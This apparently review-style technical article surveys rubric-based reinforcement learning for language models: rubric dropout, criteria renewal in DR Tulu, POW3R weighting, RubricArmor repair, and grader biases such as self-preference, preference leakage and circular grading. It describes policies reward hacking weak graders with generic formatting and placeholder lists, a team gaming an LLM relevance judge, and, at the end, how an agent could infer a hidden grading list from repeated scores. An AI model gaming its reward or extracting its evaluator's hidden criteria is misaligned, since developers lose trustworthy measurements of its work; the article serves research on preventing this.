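
*Rubric Dropout* describes the simpler method. At each training step, the program leaves out a random share of the criteria and calculates the reward from the rest:

masked reward = Σ(mₖ × wₖ × gₖ) ÷ Σ(mₖ × wₖ)

The weight wₖ and the grader's mark gₖ are the same as in the ordinary reward. The mask mₖ is 1 if criterion k counts at this step and 0 otherwise.

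Suppose an answer names options 1 to 4 from a list of ten with equal weights. Its reward without a mask is 0.4. If the mask keeps options 1, 2, 3, 7 and 9, the reward is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. If it keeps the other five, the reward is 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2. The average over many masks is still 0.4.

The program always keeps at least three criteria, and evaluations use the full list. The grader still marks every criterion in a single call, so dropout requires no extra grader calls.

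Within a step, all answers to a prompt must share one mask. GRPO compares the answers in a group, which only makes sense if the program scores them all on the same criteria. Suppose two identical answers both name options 1 to 5. If the program scored one on options 1 to 5 and the other on options 6 to 10, their rewards would be 1 and 0, and training would push the probability of the same text both up and down. A shared mask gives identical answers identical rewards. It also gives the whole group the same denominator, which cancels out when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

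The idea comes from dropout in neural networks, which randomly switches off units during training so that the network can't depend on any one of them. Rubrics often contain generic criteria such as "well-organized", which a policy can meet on every prompt by opening with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever it says. Randomly dropping criteria makes the reward for meeting any one of them less dependable.

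Suppose two answers each score 4 points above their group's average. The first gets its whole lead from a single criterion, while the second leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 2 points. But the first lead is always either 4 or 0, while the second is between 1 and 3 seven times out of eight. Training on the single-criterion lead is therefore noisier, which may slow the learning of shortcuts.

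The researchers treat this as intuition, not an established mechanism. The intuition seems weakest for the generic criteria it is supposed to explain. Each prompt has its own mask, so even with half the criteria dropped, about half of the prompts that reward a tidy summary still do so at any step.

### What dropout preserved

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions from RubricHub, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the models' answers to questions from other tests. The medical models answered HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations from HealthBench, and the science models answered ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions.

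RubricHub's science questions come from ResearchQA, so 335 of ResearchQA's 703 evaluation questions were also in the training data, though with different criteria. The researchers excluded those 335 questions from the reported scores.

Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy showed the same pattern of reward hacking that Mahmoud and colleagues found. The stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. On ResearchQA, the stronger grader's score had fallen about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

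The table gives the stronger grader's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policies. The late average covers steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | HealthBench-Hard, best | HealthBench-Hard, late average | ResearchQA, best | ResearchQA, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout hardly changed the best scores, but it made the later decline smaller. The difference persisted when the researchers extended training to two full passes through the data.

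Stopping training at its peak would have helped more than dropout did. The best late average on ResearchQA, 57.4, is ten points below the peak that the policy without dropout reached. However, a developer needs a strong grader to find that peak, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs about 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so dropout is most useful to developers who can't afford to check with a strong grader.

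The gains at 8 billion parameters were largest on criteria that require substance. At step 600, the science policy trained with half the criteria dropped met 55.9% of the criteria that require a comparison, compared with 41.9% without dropout. The gain was smaller on criteria that require an example, from 59.5% without dropout to 63.4% with it. At 4 billion parameters, the science policy met almost the same share of all criteria at that step with half dropped (38.2%) as with none dropped (38.1%).

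Dropout also kept the answers more varied. Late in training, the policies without it wrote mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit. Entropy, which is higher when the model's next word is harder to predict, averaged 0.295 on science questions without dropout and 0.347 with it. The medical policies showed a smaller difference in the same direction. Entropy reflects variety in wording, so a policy could keep it high while suggesting the same few options every time.

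Dropping too many criteria removes the benefit. On HealthBench-Hard, the late average was 28.7 with 20% of the criteria dropped, 28.5 with 40%, and 27.7 with 60%, which is half a point below the policy without dropout. The researchers had expected dropout to fail at some rate, because the few remaining criteria no longer cover every aspect of a good answer. But the score was lower at 40% than at 30% or 50%, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

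The researchers trained each configuration only once, except for the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with half the criteria dropped, which they trained twice. Those two runs had late averages of 26.2 and 23.1. The same model without dropout scored 23.2, so one run was 3 points better and the other was about the same. The gain of about 2 points on HealthBench-Hard in the table could therefore easily be chance. The 7-point gain on ResearchQA is less likely to be chance, and the smaller science models also gained between 2 and 5 points.

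### Dropping near-duplicates together

Rubrics often contain several criteria for the same point. For example, RubricHub has a prompt about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury in which a bone slips out of place. Three of its 16 criteria are differently worded versions of the statement that the injury becomes rare after about age five. If dropout removes one of them, the other two still reward that statement.

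Block dropout groups such criteria and drops them together. If three criteria each have an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear at once only one time in eight (0.5³), whereas a block with the same 50% chance disappears half the time.

The researchers built the blocks before training by using an embedding model to link pairs of criteria whose similarity exceeded a fixed threshold. They split any group of linked criteria that grew too large, because a chain of links can join criteria that share only a topic.

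Across the two subjects and three model sizes, the late average was 0.8 to 2.8 points higher with block dropout than with ordinary dropout. The 2.8-point gain came from the medical policy that the researchers trained twice with each method, and is the difference between the later runs. In the earlier runs, ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher. Block dropout scored higher in the other five comparisons, so a small benefit seems likely.

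### Why dropout doesn't hide the list

If half the criteria are dropped at random each time a prompt comes up, each criterion has a 50% chance of counting that time. After five passes through the data, the number Mahmoud and colleagues used, about 97% of the criteria would have counted at least once.

The runs in *Rubric Dropout* were shorter, covering the data about 1.3 times in 600 steps. In the runs that dropped half the criteria, roughly four in ten therefore never counted for their own prompt. This made almost no difference to how many criteria the policy met. According to GPT-4o-mini, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy earned 97.6% of the full reward on its training prompts late in training, compared with 98.0% without dropout.

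GPT-4o-mini's generous grading explains some of this, but overlap between criteria probably explains more. In a sample of saved science answers, dropping half the criteria removed only about 20% of the variation in reward, because the grader reached much the same verdicts on the remaining half. A policy can therefore learn to meet a criterion that never counts toward its reward, as long as similar criteria do.

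A developer can hide a criterion only by leaving it and anything similar out of every training step. The criterion is then part of a held-out list, which is a different safeguard from dropout.

### Writing new criteria from the policy's answers

Dropout never adds anything to a list. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, extended the list throughout training. DR Tulu is an open research agent with 8 billion parameters that searches the web and scientific papers, then writes long answers with citations. The researchers first trained it to imitate examples from GPT-5, then used reinforcement learning with criteria that changed at every step:

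1. Before training, a program searches the web for each question. GPT-4.1 reads the results and writes initial criteria, which count throughout training.
2. At each step, the policy researches and answers the question several times.
3. GPT-4.1 reads all the answers, the search results behind them and the current criteria, then writes new criteria. A positive criterion describes a strength or a relevant finding that the list lacks. A negative criterion describes a bad habit, such as copying source text word for word to score well on citations.
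4. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, gives each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion, and the program uses the weighted total to update the policy.
5. The program removes any added criterion on which all the answers got the same mark. It ranks the others by the standard deviation of their marks and keeps a fixed number from the top.

The school-leaving question from the Reddit dataset shows how the removal works. Here are five invented criteria that GPT-4.1 might have added, with marks for four answers. The program can keep only two of these criteria.

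| Added criterion | Marks | Standard deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions switching to an online school | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.50 | Kept |
| Explains how to catch up on missed credits | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.43 | Kept |
| Suggests working part-time while at school | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.22 | Removed |
| Mentions talking to a counsellor | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | Removed |
| Mentions taking a year out | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Removed |

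Removing criteria that all the answers meet, or that none of them meet, doesn't change how the answers compare at this step. Such criteria are common. When Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) trained policies on fixed rubrics in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, every answer in a group got the same mark on between 52% and 81% of the criteria.

Removing a criterion could cause a problem later in training. The policy has learned to mention a counsellor but has never suggested taking a year out. If an answer eventually does, the list will no longer have a criterion that rewards it, unless GPT-4.1 writes a new one. The initial criteria don't have this problem because the program never removes them.

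Identical marks can also mean that the answers are too similar, or that the criteria miss real differences between them. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*. Their program skips groups of near-identical answers, saves the groups whose differences the rubric misses, and uses those to train the model that writes the rubrics. It switches to training that model only when rewards have stopped distinguishing answers for a while. They report better results on all eight of their tasks than with a fixed schedule for updating the rubrics.

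### What renewal was worth

To test the effect of the new criteria, Shao and colleagues also trained a policy on the initial criteria alone. Its average score on three tests was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training went on. The policy didn't train on the criteria for those tests, which people had written or checked, so the benefit extends beyond the lists used for rewards.

Still, most of the improvement from training probably doesn't depend on renewing the list. Over a longer run, reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's average on four tests by 11.7 points, from 53.9 to 65.6. That is much larger than the 2-point difference, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because the tests and the length of training differ.

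How GPT-4.1 writes the initial list also matters. Shao and colleagues compared three kinds of fixed criteria in shorter runs of 500 steps. ScholarQA-CS2 tests summaries of scientific literature, and DeepResearchBench tests research on general topics.

| Criteria used for training | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 54.7 |
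| The same general instructions for every question | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 | 54.8 |
| Written for each question from memory | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 | 55.6 |
| Written for each question after a web search | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 | 56.7 |

Criteria based on a search gave the best average score, 1.1 points higher than criteria written from memory. The criteria written from memory were slightly ahead on ScholarQA-CS2, so the paper isn't quite right that the search-based criteria did consistently better. ScholarQA-CS2 also accounts for nearly all of the gains from training. ResearchQA scores fell with every kind of fixed criteria.

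Reading up on the case before writing a list of options would be the equivalent of a search. It might also make the list harder to guess than one that a similar model writes from memory.

A policy can benefit from criteria written by a model no stronger than itself. After 1,000 steps with the GPT models writing the criteria and grading, DR Tulu averaged 59.6 on the four tests. It averaged 58.3 when Qwen3-8B, the model it was built from, did both. However, a policy may share blind spots with the model that writes its criteria.

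*When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) offers evidence more directly related to leakage. It describes a program that repeatedly improves an agent's harness, meaning the software and instructions around its model. With a fixed rubric, the agent got better at the tasks used for the improvements, but the gap between its scores on those tasks and on held-out tasks kept growing. With a renewed rubric, the gap stayed smaller. Both versions used the same tasks, so the fixed rubric probably caused the extra gap. This result comes from only one model and one kind of office work.

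*EvoRubrics* (2026) trains the policy and the model that writes the rubrics together, as adversaries. It reports higher scores than training with fixed rubrics, including on tests unlike the training data.

### Criteria on which answers differ

DR Tulu's program keeps the added criteria on which answers differ most. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces POW3R, a method that uses the same signal to set weights. POW3R doesn't change the list, but during training it raises the weight of criteria that currently separate the answers and lowers the weight of the rest.

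Suppose 8 of 16 answers meet one criterion and only 1 meets another. The variance of the marks is 0.25 for the first criterion and about 0.06 for the second, so POW3R would give the first more influence. By default, it multiplies a weight by a factor between 0.67 and 1.5.

Tyagi and colleagues report that POW3R beat ordinary rubric rewards in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same level in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. They measured the average reward and the share of prompts where the answer met every required criterion.

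*Rubric Dropout* reports the opposite. In its medical experiment, POW3R's late average was 27.0, lower than the 28.2 of the policy trained with unchanged weights. The stronger grader also rejected more of the credits that GPT-4o-mini had given, 42.2% compared with 40.4%.

The training grader may explain the difference. Suppose one answer in a group contains a phrase that leads GPT-4o-mini to give credit wrongly on a criterion. The marks on that criterion then vary, so POW3R raises its weight and rewards the phrase more strongly. A better grader would make fewer such mistakes, and variation in its marks would more often reflect a real difference between answers. Yazdani and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as the grader, and their POW3R policy scored 0.9 points above one trained with ordinary GRPO.

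The same reasoning suggests that dropout may help less with a strong grader. If the grader makes few mistakes, leaving criteria out loses information and prevents little hacking. When Yazdani and colleagues scored only a random half of the criteria to reduce grading, the ordinary GRPO policy lost 2.3 points. They may have chosen the criteria differently from *Rubric Dropout*, so this isn't a clean test of the method.

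DR Tulu's good result therefore doesn't contradict POW3R's poor one. POW3R keeps its list fixed, so when the policy learns to exploit a criterion, that criterion keeps its extra weight until nearly all the answers use the trick. In DR Tulu, GPT-4.1 can write a negative criterion against the trick, the program drops an added criterion once every answer meets it, and the initial criteria always count.

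The 2-point benefit in DR Tulu is also an effect of the whole procedure. Shao and colleagues compared the procedure with having no new criteria, so the removal rule may have helped, done nothing, or done some harm that the new criteria outweighed. POW3R's 1.2-point deficit comes from a single run of a simplified version, which didn't smooth the weights over time or balance them across categories of criteria. That deficit is smaller than the 3.1-point difference between the two identical dropout runs at 4 billion parameters.

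A better test would train two policies with DR Tulu's method of writing criteria. For one, the program would remove the criteria that separate answers least, and for the other it would remove the same number at random. A stronger grader would then score both policies on held-out lists.

### Repairing the list before training

A developer can also look for a list's weaknesses before the policy learns to exploit them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, RubricArmor, in which a language model writes a first set of criteria and then attacks it by writing an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task. In one example, the only relevant criterion is that the answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

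If the grader gives the bad answer full marks, a separate judge that can't see the criteria decides whether the flaw is real and serious. The model then revises the list of criteria. The program accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a final review finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted revision.

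The researchers tested the lists on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The repaired lists scored the better answer higher in 77.1% of pairs, against 70.1% for the first drafts (ties counted as half). The lists hardly grew, with the average on one group of tests going from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria.

They then trained three small models on 2,000 real user requests. On HealthBench-Hard, the models trained with repaired lists scored 1.8 to 2.6 points higher than those trained with the first drafts. The training didn't use the test's criteria, so the gain doesn't come from learning the repaired lists.

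Yang and colleagues used one language model to write, attack, judge and repair the lists, and they acknowledge that a mistake in its judgement could end up in the criteria. The repaired list also stays fixed during training, so a policy can learn it as easily as any other. They describe their method as complementary to dropout and renewal, but they didn't test it with either.

Fan and Yoon revise criteria during training instead, based on the policy's own errors, while preserving what each one was meant to require.

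### Unlisted options

Dropout doesn't help with sound options that are missing from the list. In the invented group from the previous section, random masks leave each answer's average reward unchanged, so training still discourages answer 1, which named the most unlisted options.

Option lists may also need a lower dropout rate than rubrics. Criteria within a rubric overlap heavily, but Kostiuk and colleagues merged repeated suggestions in their Reddit lists. Dropping half of a list with little overlap would remove much more of the reward signal than the 20% measured on science rubrics. The shortest Reddit list has only four entries, so the program could drop only one under the rule that at least three must remain.

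DR Tulu's method is better suited to unlisted options. If one answer to the school-leaving question suggests an unlisted option, such as an online school, the model that writes the criteria can add it, and later answers that mention it earn a reward. The model would have to judge whether the suggestion is any good, since a new option may be a bad one. The method also can't easily reward an option that no answer mentions.

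RubricArmor could help with those. An attacker could name every listed option but deliberately leave out an important one that isn't on the list. If the judge agreed that the omission was serious, the repair would add the missing option to the list before training began.

With either method, the developer could generate the training lists and keep the experts' list for evaluation.

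## Graders that wrote, hold or were trained on the list

Even if a developer keeps the experts' list out of training, the grader still has to read it to measure coverage, which is the list's intended use. But the grader's model may also have written the list, or a developer may have trained the grader on the list or on answers scored against it. Any of these arrangements can change a score for reasons unrelated to how well the agent searched for options.

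### Why graders get a reference at all

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested how much graders depend on a reference, using 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered the questions at three levels of reasoning effort, producing six sets of answers. The same six configurations then graded every set. For twelve of the questions, Lin repeated the grading with less guidance.

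| Guidance for the graders | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Official answer and detailed criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Agreement here is measured by intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than between graders. A value of 1 would mean the choice of grader makes no difference. Removing the criteria had no measurable effect. Removing the official answer as well lowered agreement and raised the average score by 7.4% of full marks.

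The effect varied by question. On a maths problem that the graders could solve themselves, their scores separated the six sets of answers as well as before. On questions where they needed the official answer, the spread of scores shrank to about a third of what it had been. A smaller spread lowers the correlation even if graders disagree no more than before, so part of the fall to 0.628 probably comes from graders giving every answer a similar mark. The test was also small, with only twelve questions, three of which had no official answer to remove. Each grader marked each answer once, and no person graded the answers.

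When graders follow the official answer to an exam question, they usually agree on the truth, because the exam board has already settled what is right. An open decision has no settled answer, and a list of options for it includes only those its writers thought of. If the list for the school-leaving question omits online school, six graders who follow it will all withhold credit for that option. High agreement shows that graders apply a list consistently, but not that the list is complete.

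### Sound options that the list omits

Even trivia questions can have incomplete references. For *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), one of the researchers audited 100 trivia questions and found five whose reference should have allowed other answers.

Scales, Schärli and Bousquet (2025), in *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT*, found the same problem in questions whose answers are lists, such as all the films that fit a description. Some answers counted as errors appeared to be correct but missing from the reference list. The researchers revised the lists by hand, which was feasible because the collection covered only 328 possible answers, but nobody can check every possible option in a decision this way.

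The grader's design determines what happens to an unlisted option. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compares several designs, including one that checks whether the answer covers each claim in the reference and one that checks whether the reference supports each claim in the answer. In the invented case with 16 options, agent A found five of the ten listed options and three unlisted ones, while agent B recited nine listed options.

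| What the grader measures | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the list that the answer covers | 5/10 = 0.5 | 9/10 = 0.9 |
| Share of the answer that the list supports | 5/8 = 0.63 | 9/9 = 1 |

A grader that measures only coverage ignores A's three unlisted options. The other grader counts them as errors, even though they are sound, so A could raise its score from 0.63 to 1 by leaving them out.

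Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, come close to measuring how often a grader rejects a correct answer missing from its reference. They took factual questions, replaced each reference answer with a plausible wrong one, and had 13 models grade the original correct answer against it. Here are the rejection rates for four of the graders on three sets of questions:

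| Grader | NQ-Open (general) | SciQ (science) | PopQA (general) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.0% | 96.4% | 99.3% |
| GPT-4o | 96.6% | 93.7% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.2% | 63.5% | 95.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 73.4% | 40.8% | 92.3% |

The graders' task was to follow the reference, so Lee and colleagues count a rejection as the right verdict. The same behavior is a problem when an evaluator's list is incomplete, and GPT-5, the strongest of the four, was among the graders that followed the reference most closely.

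Graders also rejected some answers that matched the reference. When a science answer repeated an incorrect reference, GPT-4o accepted it only 60.5% of the time. A grader might similarly give no credit for a listed option that it judges to be foolish.

The exact rates probably don't apply to grading options. A wrong reference contradicts the correct answer, but an unlisted option such as online school can be good even if every listed option is good too. If its instructions allow it to credit unlisted options, a grader might therefore accept them more readily than correct answers that contradict its reference.

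People can find some of these mistakes by reviewing what the grader rejected. *Theoria* (2026) describes a system for verifying answers to very hard exam questions. Nine of the 105 answers it approved didn't match the answer key. The researchers judged all nine defensible, though they were reviewing their own system and chose to be generous. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) reports a similar result for graders that check for factual errors. Reviewers examined 25 apparent false alarms and found that 22 were real errors, which the labels had missed because they covered only one planted error per answer.

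### Credit for the list's wording

A grader with a list can also give too much credit to answers that resemble the list. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Knowledge*, call this format bias when the resemblance is superficial, such as the same structure or keywords. Solution fixation is their term for a grader's tendency to favour the reference's approach and penalise valid alternatives.

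The researchers first confirmed that a reference answer helped six models choose the better of two ordinary answers, raising their accuracy by 0.6 to 4.7 percentage points. They then had another model edit the worse answers to exploit the reference. On these edited pairs, DeepSeek-V3, which had gained the most from references, did 1.7 points worse with the reference than without it.

The team also copied the reference's style into answers while trying to keep their quality the same. This misled graders in all three subjects, most often in maths, where phrases such as "therefore" seemed to count in an answer's favour. Edits designed to exploit solution fixation worked on one grader, QwQ-32B, more than 45% of the time. An edit succeeded if it raised the score or made the grader miss an error, so these tests measure undeserved credit for resembling the reference and don't directly measure how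 often graders reject a different but valid solution.

Graders can also make the reverse mistake and reject a correct answer because of its form. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a program that rejected 0.028672 because the answer key had the equivalent fraction, 448/15625. On 500 maths problems, the program wrongly rejected 52 answers. Replacing it with a language model didn't solve the problem, because the model wrongly rejected 81 answers and wrongly accepted 168. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four widely used checking programs on their own reference answers, and the programs accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them.

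Options have no exact equivalents like these, so a grader has to decide how closely an answer must match. On legal questions in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), people accepted but a model grader rejected 10.8% of all answers, while the reverse happened for only 0.9%. The researchers attribute the disagreement to correct answers that were less specific than the official ones. An agent that has memorised the list avoids this risk because it can give each option at the right level of detail.

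### When the grader's model wrote the list

A model that grades with a list it wrote may undervalue the options it overlooked when writing the list. The list will also be in the model's own style, which may favour agents that write the same way. Li, Liu and colleagues found inflated scores when the list came from the same model as the report-writing system, but that result concerns the writer of the answer, not the grader.

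Lin's study includes a small test of a grader that prepared its own reference. GPT-5.6 Sol extracted the questions and grading criteria from the exam documents, and Lin later used it as an extra grader. Its scores differed from the main graders' average by 0.030 to 0.039 of full marks, about as much as the scores of Claude Opus 5, which had no part in the extraction. This is reassuring, but Sol mostly copied what exam boards had published, and a model that invents a list of options has far more room to build in its own preferences.

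Graders also tend to favour their own answers, even with fixed criteria. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models grade one another's work, partly on criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a test. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models, though 97% of its verdicts on code were right. On HealthBench, it rated its own answers about 4 points higher than a panel of models did.

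*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every grader ranked its own answer higher than outside graders did. Removing the rubric didn't weaken the effect, and hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of it. People wrote the HealthBench criteria, so this bias comes from the link between grader and answer, and changing the list may not remove it.

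Lin found no such preference. The average scores for the two models' answers differed by at most 0.012, whichever of the two did the grading. This may be because most of the exam questions had an official answer, but that can't be the whole explanation, since Pombal and colleagues found the bias even on objective tests. An evaluator can avoid the issue by using a grader unrelated to both the agent and the list's author.

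### Agents trained on the grader's answers

An agent can pick up a grader's preferences from its training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned separate copies of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students in pairs on two public tests.

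For each student in a pair, they compared its win rate from the judge that wrote its training data with its average win rate from both judges:

excess = (win rate from own judge − average win rate) ÷ average win rate

The preference leakage score is the average of the two students' excesses. Suppose each student wins 60% of comparisons under its own judge and 40% under the other's. Each student's average win rate is 50%, so each excess is 10 ÷ 50, or 20%, and the score is also 20%.

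| Pair of judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama don't prove that these judges were fair. The score measures only how the two judges differ, so it would also be near zero if both preferred the same kind of answer.

The effect was larger when the models were more closely related. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% when each judge had written the training data, 8.9% when the judge was another model from the same series, and 2.8% when it was from a different series in the same family. The effect also depended on the type of training. The score was 5.2% for students that learned from the larger models' preferences between pairs of answers, and −2.7% for students that only saw four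 examples in the prompt.

Style explains part of the bias. In a separate run, the bias score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style. Removing distinctive wording lowered it to 11.2%. The judges could barely tell which answers came from their own student models, so asking a grader whether it recognises an answer wouldn't reveal the bias.

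These judges had no list, and the bias was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as maths. A grader that checks for listed options has less scope to apply its own preferences. It still has to decide whether the agent's wording matches an entry, so an agent trained on the grader's writing could gain an advantage in borderline cases.

### Graders trained on the list

A grader trained on the list may apply it even when the list isn't in the prompt. If the grader trained on answers scored for coverage, it may also have learned that unlisted options earn nothing. Anyone able to query the grader could then infer the list from its scores.

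An experiment on a related kind of training suggests how far this habit could spread. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A correct answer was supposed to earn 1, a wrong one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5, but another model judged which answers were correct.

The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that the 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered correctly. A strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama refused to answer 98% of new questions about former states whose capitals it had known. When the researchers prevented it from saying "I don't know", it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly.

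They then copied another judge's verdicts and changed only those on the 12 answers. Llama refused 31% of the new questions when none of the 12 answers was rejected, 85% when four were, and 97% when all were. Verdicts on single answers had little effect elsewhere. Graders that had the correct answers improved performance on new questions by only about one answer in a hundred.

When the judge had the reference answer, the model refused none of the former capitals. That protection depends on a complete reference. If option lists regularly omit one kind of option, such as asking a charity for help, a grader that follows them will always reject it, and a model trained on that grader's verdicts could learn to avoid or reject it in new cases. The effect may be weaker for options, because "I don't know" earned a guaranteed half point here, while leaving out an option usually earns nothing.

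### Circular grading

Grading becomes circular when a system contains the grader that scores it. In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) studied this with UMBRELA, a tool that uses a language model to label how relevant a passage is to a search query (*UMBRELA*, 2024).

UMBRELA's developers used it to grade 75 search systems at TREC 2024. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024), they compared its ranking of the systems with the ranking by human assessors. The two agreed closely, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders, so it runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones.

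Clarke and Dietz simulated what would happen if every system used UMBRELA. They re-sorted each system's results by UMBRELA's labels, then graded the re-sorted results with the same labels and with human ones.

| Systems compared | Tau before | Tau after |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not reported | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not reported | −0.40 |

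The fair comparison for 0.63 is 0.84, because 0.89 includes 15 weak systems that are easy to rank. Agreement among the top 20 was already poor and fell only a little further. Re-sorting by the same labels also makes systems more alike, so more of their order is due to chance, and people had judged results for only 27 queries. The inflated scores are clearer evidence. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels.

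One team had already exploited this weakness deliberately by building a system that sorted passages using a language model's relevance judgements. The system ranked 5th under UMBRELA but 28th under human assessment.

Using a grader inside a system can still improve it. Human scores rose consistently in the simulation, a point Dietz stresses in a later article, *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*. The problem arises when the same signal is also used to measure the result. If evaluators defined the relevant documents as the top 20 from BM25, an old keyword-based search method, BM25 would get a perfect score even though it isn't a perfect search engine. Dietz recommends checking the grader against new human judgements in every round of testing, because developers can build any automatic safeguard into their systems.

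An agent that lists options could use a grader in the same way, by drafting 30 options and keeping the 10 that a copy of the grader scores highest. This improves the answer if the grader is good at recognising sound options. But if the grader was trained on the list, its scores give the agent information about part of the list even though the agent never sees it, much as Crucible benefited from having the grader's facts.

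### Grading the same answers three times

An evaluator can measure a list's influence by grading the same answers with the list, without it, and with a second list by independent authors. There is a partial precedent in *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), where models graded maths solutions again with a reference solution but could still accept other valid methods. For options, the check could work like this:

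1. Extract every option from the agents' answers, reword it neutrally, and have people mark whether it is on the first list.
2. Ask the grader whether a competent decision-maker should have considered each option. Give it the facts of the case every time, and tell it that a list may be incomplete.
3. Run the three gradings in separate sessions, because a grader's earlier scores can bias its later ones, the problem that *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines.
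4. Have people who haven't seen either list judge a sample of the options on which the gradings differ.

Here is an invented result for 200 options, showing how many received credit:

| Options | With the first list | Without a list | With the second list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 on the first list | 97 | 82 | 64 |
| 100 not on the first list | 9 | 56 | 35 |

Without a list, the grader credits 47 more of the unlisted options. Some of these may be weak, since graders without a reference can be too generous, as Lin's were. But the second list raises the number credited from 9 to 35, which suggests that agents were losing credit for sound options because of the first list. The human review in step 4 would show how many of the rest deserve credit.

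A grader that has trained on the first list might produce 96 and 11 in the middle column, almost the same as when it is given the list. Those scores could also occur if most of the unlisted options were bad, so the evaluator should check the human verdicts before attributing the scores to the grader. Repeating the first grading with the agents' original wording would show how much credit comes from matching the list's phrasing.

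The second team needs to write its list without seeing the first list or the agents' answers. It may still overlook the same options as the first team, so the reviewers should also check some options that received no credit in any of the three gradings.

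## Hiding a list and replacing it

A hidden list can still leak, because every score reveals something about its contents. Exam boards and statisticians have worked on this problem for decades. Their methods either limit what scores reveal or replace the questions before too many people know them.

### How much a score reveals

Suppose a hidden list has 10 options, and the agent knows that they come from a pool of 40 candidates. The number of possible lists is

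C(40, 10) = 40! ÷ (10! × 30!) = 847,660,528

Identifying one of the 847,660,528 possible lists takes log₂ 847,660,528 ≈ 29.7 bits of information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A coverage score has 11 possible values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, so it carries at most log₂ 11 ≈ 3.46 bits. Since 29.7 / 3.46 ≈ 8.6, the agent needs at least 9 scores to be sure of identifying the list.

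In practice it would need more scores, because the 11 values aren't equally likely. An agent that names ten candidates at random matches between one and four listed options 91% of the time, and its score carries only about 2.3 bits on average. At that rate, it would need about 13 scores and have to choose each answer cleverly. An agent that tries one candidate at a time needs up to 39 scores.

The form of the feedback makes a large difference:

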